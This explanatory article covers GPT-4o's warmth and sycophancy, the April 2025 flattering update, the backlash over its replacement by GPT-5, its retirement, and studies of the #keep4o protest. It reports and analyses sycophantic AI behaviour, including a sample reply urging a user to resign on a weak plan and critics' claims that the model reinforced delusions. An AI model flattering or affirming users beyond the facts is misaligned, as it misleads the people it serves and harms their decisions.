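# Divergent user preferences for warmth and the backlash over GPT-4o's retirement

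## GPT-4o, warmth and sycophancy

GPT-4o is a large language model from the American company OpenAI that was the standard model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, for more than a year. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o drew complaints that ChatGPT had begun to flatter people. The news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes fawning replies even where nothing called for agreement, and OpenAI quickly withdrew the update. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5, and users complained that ChatGPT had become cold. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, OpenAI restored the old model after users protested and later acknowledged that some of them preferred its conversational style. The two complaints may have come from different people, who want different things from a chatbot. They may also have been about different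 things, since friendliness and flattery are easy to confuse but need not go together.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. Using OpenAI's release records, Wu counts 451 days, up to 7 August 2025, in which it was ChatGPT's default model. No other model except the original ChatGPT model has been the default for so long. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 641 days after its release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by the spring of 2025, and conceded that no single default could suit all of them.

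OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, so two people who talk about "GPT-4o" may remember somewhat different chatbots.

### How a model gets its manner

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. At that stage it has no settled way of talking to people, and can continue a sermon or a quarrel equally well. Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training procedure, which has two main stages.

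In the first stage, people or existing models write replies that OpenAI considers ideal, and OpenAI trains the new model to produce similar ones. If these examples are chatty and sympathetic, the model will tend to be too.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the developer's system scores them and changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each kind of score is a reward signal. OpenAI says it tries to measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's behaviour.

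A hypothetical example shows why the weights matter. Suppose training rewards only accuracy and liking. A candid reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for liking, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80 per cent of the weight, the candid reply gets 0.82 and the flattering one 0.66, so training pushes the model towards candour. If accuracy carries only 40 per cent, the candid reply gets 0.66 and the flattering one 0.78, so training pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody has instructed it to flatter and only the weights have changed. Real training involves more signals, and OpenAI's account gives no weights, but the company concluded that the April 2025 update had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

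Before releasing a new version, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. The comparison includes thumbs data, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to single replies. OpenAI also looks at usage patterns and at side-by-side comparisons, in which a person sees two replies and picks one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which people pick its reply.

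### Warmth

Warmth is a manner of reply that conveys friendliness, care and empathy, whether or not the content is true. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer positive intent. The idea comes from the stereotype content model in social psychology, which treats warmth as a core dimension of how people judge one another, based on whether they think someone means to help or harm them. Under the paper's definition, a warm reply also signals trustworthiness, even if the reply doesn't deserve trust.

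Ibrahim and colleagues describe warmth in text through fairly ordinary features of language, such as expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns like "we", an informal register and validating phrases. Their metric for warmth compares a text with the language of cooperative relationships (a friend, a mentor) and of distant or competitive ones (a stranger, an examiner). They also trained models on "cold" replies, meaning replies that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral, but not necessarily rude or hostile.

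### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. In everyday use, the word also implies a motive. The dictionary entries that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects mostly describe someone who flatters the powerful to gain an advantage. Language model researchers can set the motive aside and examine the model's replies.

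Before the April update, OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The edition of 11 April 2025 allowed the assistant to empathise with a user's view but not to change its stance solely to agree (OpenAI, 2025). When asked for criticism, the assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" and not as a "sponge that doles out praise". In one worked example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The approved reply expresses sympathy, admits that the assistant cannot predict her answer and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. The forbidden reply is also kind, but it assures him that she will forgive him if he is truly sorry, which the model has no grounds to claim.

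*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can show either agreement or praise without the other. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives a fairly exact test for sycophantic agreement on matters of fact. Agreement is sycophantic when the model repeats a user's false claim but gives the true answer when asked the same question neutrally. The neutral question separates sycophancy from ignorance, because a model that doesn't know the answer may also repeat the false claim.

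Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term social sycophancy for affirming users' actions, perspectives and self-image. A model can do this while contradicting what the user literally said. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it rejects their claim but still tells them what they hoped to hear. Most personal questions have no agreed correct answer, so Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy by comparing models' replies with people's. Across 11 models, the AI replies affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human replies did. The human baseline came partly from votes on a Reddit forum, so that community's norms affect the comparison.

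There is less agreement about whether social sycophancy is always a fault. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports broad agreement that a model should not give up a sound judgement to please a user, but says the merit of the social kind depends on context. Some uncritical comfort does not obviously harm a bereaved person. The measures may also pick up more than sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* started from a list of facets that included "excitement" and "over-affiliation", and a reply could plausibly score on those for its tone alone.

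### Four replies to one message

A hypothetical case illustrates the distinction. A user tells a chatbot that she will quit her job on Friday to start a meal-kit delivery business, and asks what it thinks. She has enough savings for four months and no customers, and her plan depends on getting 300 subscribers in the first month.

| | Candid | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "I can hear how much you want this, and I'd love to see it work. The numbers worry me, though. 300 subscribers in a month, starting from none, is very unlikely, and your savings leave no room for a slow start. Could we plan a trial with twenty households before you resign?" | "I'm so happy for you! It takes real courage to back yourself, and you've clearly thought this through. People will feel your passion and the subscribers will come. Hand in that notice. We've got this!" |
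| **Cold** | "The plan is weak. It assumes 300 subscribers in month one with no existing customers, and the savings run out in month four. Test demand before resigning." | "The plan is sound. 300 subscribers is a reasonable first-month target and four months of savings is adequate. Resigning on Friday fits the launch schedule." |

The replies differ in manner between rows and in substance between columns. The two candid replies give the same verdict and advice. The two sycophantic replies also agree with each other, but following their advice may cost her a salary.

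People tend to forget that a reply can be both cold and sycophantic, since such a reply contains no compliments and sounds like an analyst's memo. Some evidence suggests that this neutral tone makes it more persuasive. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either shifted its stance towards theirs or kept a balanced view, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Shifting its stance made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered people's trust in it, but made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised their trust. The complimentary tone included open praise, so it is not quite warmth as defined above, and the result applies more to visible flattery than to kindness.

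Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of agreement and warmth separately. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply, which either affirmed the person's actions or did not, in a style that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. On a seven-point scale, those who read an affirming reply rated themselves about two points more in the right, and they were about 28 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The style of the reply made no significant difference to either result, so a colder tone would not have removed the harm from a single affirming reply. However, because the researchers fixed the content of the replies in advance, the experiment does not show whether training a model to sound warmer also makes it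 agree more.

People cannot always recognise sycophancy from the wording alone. If the woman with the meal-kit business had 280 signed orders and two years of savings, "the plan is sound" would be a fair assessment. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that politeness, empathy and rapport look much the same whether they support a person or reinforce a mistake, and that better detection software cannot settle a case until someone has decided what counts as sycophancy.

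### Liking a reply and gaining from it

People also differ in how they receive the same reply, and they do so in two separate ways.

One difference between users is which style of reply they like. If two people with the same weak plan get the same warm and candid reply, one may feel that somebody is on her side, while the other may wish the chatbot would skip the sympathy and get to the numbers. Neither is mistaken. If users differed only in this way, offering a choice of styles would do much to satisfy everybody.

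The other is a difference in effect, where the same manner of reply helps one user and harms another, whatever each thinks of it. A person who shuts out blunt criticism may take in a warning about her savings only because it was put kindly. Another may read the kind opening as approval, skim the rest and resign from his job. A colder reply would have been safer for him, even if he had enjoyed it less.

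A person may also like a reply that harms them. The user who reads "Hand in that notice" may well press thumbs-up immediately, four months before her savings run out. Thumbs data would record that she liked the reply, and an A/B test might record that she came back the next day.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who used the sycophantic version came away more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Whether this is harmful depends on the conflict, because some participants may not have owed anyone an apology, and nobody independently assessed their accounts. Because the figures are differences between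 group averages, they don't show whether the people who liked the sycophantic chatbot most were also the ones it affected most.

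## The replacement, return and final retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began to remove eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes the release notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. They set no transition period, and the older models disappeared from a user's account as soon as GPT-5 reached it. When users reopened old conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 answered instead.

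Developers kept access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets other software send messages to a model. OpenAI publishes a policy on how it withdraws models from the API, but it gave users of the ChatGPT app no warning.

OpenAI had a sensible reason to simplify ChatGPT's model menu. It listed names like GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, and few newcomers could tell which model was best. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess" in a press briefing (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Willison points out that many people had stayed with GPT-4o because it was the default, and had missed a year of better models. GPT-5 relied instead on routing, in which the service chooses which model answers each message. But OpenAI didn't have to withdraw GPT-4o to make these changes. It could have changed the default model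 and left GPT-4o on the menu, which is roughly what it did within a week.

### The reversal

On 8 August Altman and several colleagues held a public question session on Reddit. According to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest recurring theme. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and Altman replied that he was working on something. Others argued more calmly, including one who asked why OpenAI was removing GPT-4o and the other variants when people "all have unique communication styles". Shortly before noon in California, by Willison's timing, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. He said he would watch usage to decide how long to keep it.

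Altman also posted twice on X that day. One post, which Willison (2025) reproduces in a separate entry, repeated the promise about GPT-4o and listed fixes to GPT-5. In the other, Altman admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, though he maintained that GPT-5 was better in most ways. He added that users held "very different opinions on the relative strength of GPT-4o vs GPT-5" (IBNS, *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash, assures warmer tone*, 2025). *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Zvi's collection of reactions to the launch, includes a longer extract. In it, Altman wrote that some users want "cold logic" while others want warmth and a different kind of emotional intelligence, much as some people love emojis and others never want to see one. He promised to make GPT-5 warmer soon and said that proper customisation for each user would take longer.

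In these posts Altman treated the problem as a difference in user preferences. Three days later he wrote about a harder problem, user attachment. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* dates that post to 11 August, and *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) preserves nearly all of its text.

Altman presented the post as his own current thinking, not OpenAI's official position. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI had been tracking it for about a year. He called the sudden withdrawal of the old models a mistake, but the reason he gave was that users depended on them in their workflows. He also wrote that a small percentage of users cannot tell reality from fiction or role-play, and that he did not want ChatGPT to reinforce delusions in mentally fragile users.

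Altman thought the right response to such extreme cases was fairly clear, and worried more about subtle ones. Many people use ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach. If someone gets good advice, moves towards their own goals and becomes more satisfied with life over the years, he would count that as a success even if they rely on ChatGPT a lot. He thought it was bad if ChatGPT made someone feel better after each conversation but nudged them away from their long-term well-being without their noticing, or if someone wanted to use it less and felt unable to.

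Altman was now describing a difference in how the models affected users, which offering a choice of models would not fix. He hoped ChatGPT could learn how people were doing by talking to them about their short-term and long-term goals. That might identify some people who are worse off, but those who don't know it may not be able to report it.

Press accounts differ on when OpenAI agreed to bring back GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates Altman's promise to Sunday, 10 August, but his own posts show that he made it on Friday, 8 August, about a day after GPT-5's launch. Access returned in stages, which may partly explain the discrepancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) described a setting that let users turn older models back on, and by 12 August Altman had announced that GPT-4o was "back in the model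 picker for all paid users by default".

Altman used that phrase to mean that GPT-4o now appeared on every paying user's menu without a change of settings. GPT-5 remained the default model. GPT-4o had become a legacy model, an older model that is no longer the default but can still be selected. Other old models, such as o3, appeared only if the user turned on a setting. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew GPT-4o.

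People on the free plan did not get GPT-4o back. They made up 98 per cent of ChatGPT's users, according to a figure in Zvi's collection. Windows Central objected that this left many vulnerable people without the companion they had lost unless they paid $20 a month.

Altman gave reporters a fuller explanation later that month. OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, a digest of one such interview, reports that he personally decided to restore GPT-4o, and that OpenAI released an update to make GPT-5 warmer about an hour before the dinner where he spoke. He told Platformer that the company had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with a better model and had not considered parasocial attachment, a sense of relationship with someone or something that cannot reciprocate. He believed that only a very small percentage of users had formed such an attachment.

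### What else went wrong that week

Some people complained that week for reasons other than missing a warm companion. GPT-5 had a bad launch, and several of its faults would have annoyed people who had no attachment to GPT-4o.

The worst problem at GPT-5's launch was probably the routing. GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a group of models, some quick and cheap, others slower because they work through a problem before answering. The automatic switcher between them was broken for much of launch day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) describes users posting examples of its simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. Some of their questions had never reached the slower models, which might have answered them correctly.

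Routing remained erratic even when the switcher worked. Zvi quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor with early access, who found that GPT-5 treated one hard request as easy about two-thirds of the time. Mollick warned that a user might get one of the best available models and one of the worst in one conversation. Someone used to GPT-4o's fairly steady manner could easily have experienced that as a change of personality.

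Usage limits were another grievance. The Decoder reports that, at launch, Plus subscribers could send 100 messages every three hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model, and 200 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking, the slower version. Zvi notes that OpenAI meant the tightest limits to be temporary but that people took them to be permanent. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) adds that users found GPT-5's replies too short. This complaint is hard to classify because a brief reply can seem cold even when its wording is friendly.

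People also lost ways of working they had built around particular models. Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, "emotional nuance" and role-play, and said the change had damaged their ability to work. Another user, in Zvi's collection, missed other models. This user had liked switching between o3 for problem-solving and GPT-4.5 for discussing song lyrics, and did not want one model for both.

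The hidden switching also made users distrustful. Platformer reports that some suspected OpenAI of sending their questions to cheaper models, and Goldman found people who thought the company was deliberately deceiving them. High expectations made matters worse, since Altman had promised even free users something like PhD-level intelligence. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that the main problem was that there was no noticeable leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

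The volume of protest in the first days is therefore a poor measure of how many people missed GPT-4o's warmth. Someone whose questions kept going to a weak model had good reason to ask for GPT-4o back, because it was the model they knew. The entrepreneur who posts as levelsio, for example, complained that he couldn't switch back to GPT-4o and that nothing GPT-5 told him worked.

The pleas for GPT-4o are hard to interpret. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that many of the private messages asking him to bring the model back were "clearly written by 4o". Another user replied that the scary thing was that GPT-4o had not written them. Both posts appear in Kellogg's thread, and neither offered evidence. People who asked a chatbot to draft their pleas may still have meant them.

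OpenAI repaired the switcher by 8 August and doubled the limits for Plus users that weekend. But some users were still campaigning for GPT-4o six months later, so the launch faults cannot explain all of the demand for it.

### The second removal

GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT lasted about six months. By late September 2025, some users had noticed that a different model sometimes answered when they chose GPT-4o and wrote about emotional or sensitive subjects, and they felt they were no longer getting GPT-4o in full. OpenAI said it was switching models for safety.

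On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. Users got 15 days, which was more notice than they had the previous August, but it is hard to call that "plenty of notice" for people who had built daily routines or long creative projects around the model.

OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro subscribers preferred its manner and had told the company they needed more time to move important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, to another model. But in August Altman had not described the return as a transition period, and had spoken of what would happen "if" OpenAI ever withdrew the model.

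OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o at that point because it had used the feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some users but did not mention the lawsuits that families had been filing since August 2025 over the model's conversations.

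Users began protesting again at once. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that a host told Altman during a live podcast on 6 February that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Altman did not discuss the retirement, but said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and that people now had to worry about them more. Some users were already trying to rebuild GPT-4o through the API.

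This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. On 13 February it removed GPT-4o and, for most users, the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular purposes. After that date no ChatGPT plan included it. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change, because they run on separate models that share a similar base with GPT-4o.

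OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, so users who had moved to it from GPT-4o soon had to move again. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models that OpenAI had recommended for their improved personality.

### What remained in the API

In its January announcement, OpenAI wrote that there were no changes in the API "at this time", which was accurate only in that it announced nothing new. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of API shutdowns, records that the company told developers on 18 November 2025 that it would remove `chatgpt-4o-latest`. It did so on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. OpenAI had kept this API version in line with the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so it was the natural alternative for anyone who missed the model's manner. The GPT-4o versions that remained in the API dated from 2024.

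VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reports the view of a critic, Terre, who welcomed GPT-4o's end. He argued that training on human ratings had made the model prone to flattery, emotional mirroring and reinforcing delusions, all of which can look like care in the short term. He saw the movement to save the model as a symptom of this, because people resist losing a model that pleases them so well. Experiments showing how much people like sycophantic replies give his argument some support. But people would also protest against losing something that had helped them, so the protest alone can't establish whether users were responding to flattery, real help or both.

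OpenAI has since set shutdown dates for the remaining text versions. On 22 April 2026 it announced that the original version, from May 2024, would shut down on 23 October. By mid-November OpenAI no longer listed that version among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead as planned. On 14 October it announced that the last two versions, from August and November 2024, would shut down on 14 January 2027.

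| Where people used GPT-4o | OpenAI's notice | End of access | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | None | From 7 August 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API, `chatgpt-4o-latest` | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
| API, version of May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 (scheduled) | 6 months |
| API, versions of August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 3 months |

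OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster timeline, and three months for specialised variants. The two remaining versions, in the last row, appear to be generally available models, but their users got only three months' notice, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list. On 30 October, a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the January shutdown came "without required notice". Nobody had replied by mid-November.

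### The campaign for the weights

The campaign to save GPT-4o has continued since the model was removed from ChatGPT, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI. The main petition, on Change.org, asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o as an option in both ChatGPT and the API. It dates from April 2025, before the first removal, and passed 20,000 signatures after the January announcement. By 11 October 2026, it had 23,930.

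Since early 2026 some campaigners have asked instead for the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with the weights, the network's design and enough computing power could run GPT-4o without OpenAI. A petition of 2 February 2026 calls for the company to release the weights and the design under a licence for non-commercial research. It had only 472 signatures in October, about one for every fifty on the main petition. Most people who wanted GPT-4o presumably wanted to talk to it in ChatGPT and had little use for weights they could not run at home. The main petition also started many months earlier, so the gap probably exaggerates the difference in support.

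On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought hundreds of paper cranes and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life.

At the end of July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. That version predates the sycophantic update of April 2025. The coalition argued that release would be safe because OpenAI, in its August 2024 assessment of GPT-4o, had rated the risks in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous behaviour as low. But the assessment is older than the version the coalition wants, and those three ratings don't cover emotional reliance or the reinforcement of delusions, the harms GPT-4o's critics usually have in mind. After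 a release, OpenAI also couldn't correct or withdraw copies that other people were running. The coalition also asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights while it decides.

On 7 October, a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba published another proposal, asking OpenAI to adopt a general policy for archiving retired models and to release GPT-4o's weights under it, without the training data, training methods or internal tools. He compared this to asking for the finished dish, not the recipe. He also thought it inconsistent for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o as obsolete while treating it as too valuable to release. The company could answer that an obsolete model may still reveal something to competitors or cause harm if released, but according to 量子位 it has not responded to the campaign's requests.

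One week after BlueBeba's proposal, OpenAI gave notice that it would retire the last two API versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Customised models that developers have trained from these versions will stop working the same day, including any that users built to imitate the old ChatGPT personality. After that, nobody will be able to use the text version of GPT-4o through OpenAI unless a developer has bought dedicated capacity to run it, which OpenAI sometimes sells for retired models.

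## Who wanted GPT-4o back, and who did not

Nearly 24,000 people have signed the main petition to keep GPT-4o, but their signatures don't show whether they missed a companion, a writing partner or simply having a choice. Several researchers have looked for the reasons in online posts. Most of their samples consist of people who cared enough to complain in public, so the research is a much better guide to the protest than to what ChatGPT users in general wanted.

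### What the protesters missed

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 381 accounts. The posts date from 6 to 14 August 2025, a period that covers GPT-4o's first removal and its return. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained, such as treating GPT-4o as a companion, sharing one's private life with it or relying on it to get work done.

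About 27 per cent of the posts (402) expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. About 13 per cent (192) showed dependence on it as a tool, and 6.3 per cent (93) showed both. The two groups overlapped considerably, since nearly half of the posts that showed dependence also expressed attachment. Lai quotes one user who called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business", which could express either attachment or dependence.

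Almost 59 per cent of the posts fitted none of the ten themes. This isn't very surprising, since a coder has little to classify in a post that only demands the model's return.

These percentages are approximate. The 192 and 402 posts, less the 93 in both groups, come to 501, but Lai reports that 611 posts received at least one of the ten themes. Lai also defines the themes inconsistently, listing one-sided emotional bonding under dependence on the tool in the codebook but giving it as an example of attachment in the main text. The two coders agreed on about 95 per cent of their judgements, but most of those judgements were that a theme was absent, which is easy to agree on. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lai argues that kappa is misleadingly low when themes are rare.

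Some of the users who posted about their attachment had named their chatbot and believed that it could not survive a change of model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Others regretted that they had not been able to say goodbye. Users who complained about work said that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable, but some also objected to its manner. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," and accused it of ignoring users' emotions and making demands.

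Wu studied the same hashtag over a longer period and in many more languages, using a sample of 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting was heaviest around GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026, after Lai's sample ended. Wu left out replies, which make up 40 per cent of Lai's posts, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify the rest. The model classified 57,419 posts as clear enough to interpret, and 22,879 of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing changes to it. Each of those 22,879 posts could count towards one or two reasons.

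| Reason | Posts | Share of posts that gave a reason | Share of all interpretable posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 8,403 | 36.7% | 14.6% |
| Interaction style and response quality | 7,002 | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| User rights and legitimacy | 6,691 | 29.2% | 11.7% |
| No equivalent alternative | 6,448 | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 5,763 | 25.2% | 10.0% |
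| Personalised support and shared history | 2,597 | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| Other | 365 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

None of Wu's categories isolates warmth. The first includes emotional support, a sense of safety and the loss of a relationship. The second is closest to a liking for warmth, but also includes naturalness and understanding of context. A user who writes that GPT-4o "got" them may be praising its kindness, its understanding or both.

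Only 749 posts, about 3 per cent of those that gave a reason, cited interaction style alone, while 2,944 combined it with trust and relational continuity. Many people gave reasons that a friendlier GPT-5 would not have addressed, including the relationship they had built with GPT-4o and the way OpenAI had treated them.

A person's history with GPT-4o may have mattered as much as the model. *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025), a blog post by a doctoral student at Heidelberg University, describes discussions on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Lin argues that months of daily conversation had made each user's GPT-4o so personal that even a fresh copy of the same model could not have replaced it. Wu's figures give this some support, since 63 per cent of posts that cited personalised support or a shared history also cited trust and relational continuity.

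Wu's percentages depend on a language model's judgement, which has been only partly checked. So far one person has recoded 200 posts, and Wu compared the results with the majority view of five language models. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.52 for personalised support to 0.80 for the lack of an equivalent alternative, with 0.58 for interaction style. This is enough to show that people gave several different reasons, but the second, third and fourth reasons in the table are within about two percentage points of one another, and a better classification could easily change their order.

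Lai counted any expression of attachment, but Wu counted it only when someone gave it as a reason for keeping the model. The difference between Lai's 27 per cent and Wu's 14.6 per cent therefore does not show that attachment faded.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on attachment supports reading the protest as grief at the loss of a particular model rather than as a rational assessment of lost capability. Grief was clearly a large part of it, but people can grieve for a model and also be right that its replacement does their work less well. Nearly half of the posts in Lai's sample about dependence on the tool also expressed attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also points out that users called the later models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless" before there was any known published test of whether they were. These were impressions, and GPT-5's short replies and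 erratic routing may have contributed to them along with its tone.

### The loss of choice

Someone can object to losing the option of GPT-4o without being very attached to the model. One user in Lai's sample wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," a complaint that would apply to the removal of any model.

Lai tested whether people who complained about lost choice protested differently from others. A program searched each post for phrases about lost choice and scored the post from 0 (no such phrase) to 3 (coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed"). It also searched for language about rights, such as consent and having a say, and about grief, friendship and betrayal.

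Among posts that mentioned lost choice in any form, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts, a ratio of 1.85 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For the language of grief, the rates were 19.3 and 13.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.44 (interval 0.91 to 2.28).

Lai concludes that complaints about lost choice were associated with talk of rights but not grief. The evidence for the link with rights is fairly good. The evidence against a link with grief is weaker, because an interval of 0.91 to 2.28 is compatible with both no difference and a doubling. The intervals for rights and grief also overlap considerably, so lost choice may have had a similar association with both.

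Of the 31 posts with coercive wording, 16 (51.6 per cent) used the language of rights. Among the 41 posts that plainly said OpenAI had removed a choice, but without coercive words, 6 (14.6 per cent) used it, a rate no higher than in posts with little or no complaint about choice. Lai treats the jump as suggestive only. Even that may overstate the evidence, because the ten busiest accounts wrote 28 per cent of all the posts and one account wrote 79, so a few people's usual wording could have a large effect on a group of 31.

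Lai explains the pattern by reactance, the psychological theory that people push back when someone openly restricts their freedom. This is plausible, and it fits the first removal well, since users had no warning and no way to opt out. But an angry person may be more likely both to write "forced" and to talk about rights, and posts collected after the event are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

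Wu's larger sample gives more support to the idea that choice mattered in its own right. Of the posts that cited rights and legitimacy, 34 per cent gave it as their only reason, a higher share than for any other major reason. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46 per cent asked OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or take responsibility for its decisions, slightly more than the 42 per cent that asked for GPT-4o to stay or return. Twenty per cent asked for more control over the choice of model. Nobody has yet checked Wu's classification of demands against human judgement, so the four-point gap shouldn't carry much weight.

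People who wanted an explanation or a choice might have accepted GPT-4o's retirement if OpenAI had handled it differently. Notice or a better explanation seems much less likely to have satisfied someone who believed a friend was about to disappear.

### Differences between languages and platforms

Lai sampled only English posts, which may give a misleading picture of how often people felt attached. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025. More than nine in ten came from X, and the rest came from Reddit and YouTube. Naito counted a post as showing attachment if it described GPT-4o as a kind of person, such as a trusted partner, or tied an emotional reaction to its personality. Naito did not count technical complaints or passing jokes.

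By this definition, 58 of the Japanese posts (78 per cent) expressed attachment, compared with 29 of the English ones (38 per cent). The odds of a post expressing attachment were 5.88 times as high in Japanese as in English (95 per cent confidence interval 2.86 to 12.09). English posts contained more insults (9 per cent against 1 per cent) and more criticism of how OpenAI runs its service (8 per cent against 1 per cent). Almost a third of the English posts went into a residual category, often because they were memes or in-jokes.

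Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users think of themselves more in terms of their relationships and so describe the change as the loss of one, while English-speaking users turn more readily to protest and irony. This is a guess, because Naito did not measure how any of these users think of themselves. Simpler explanations are possible. People who joke about a loss may feel it just as much, but the definition of attachment left jokes out. The Japanese and English speakers who post about AI on X may also be different sorts of people. Naito acknowledges that language is only a rough guide to where someone lives.

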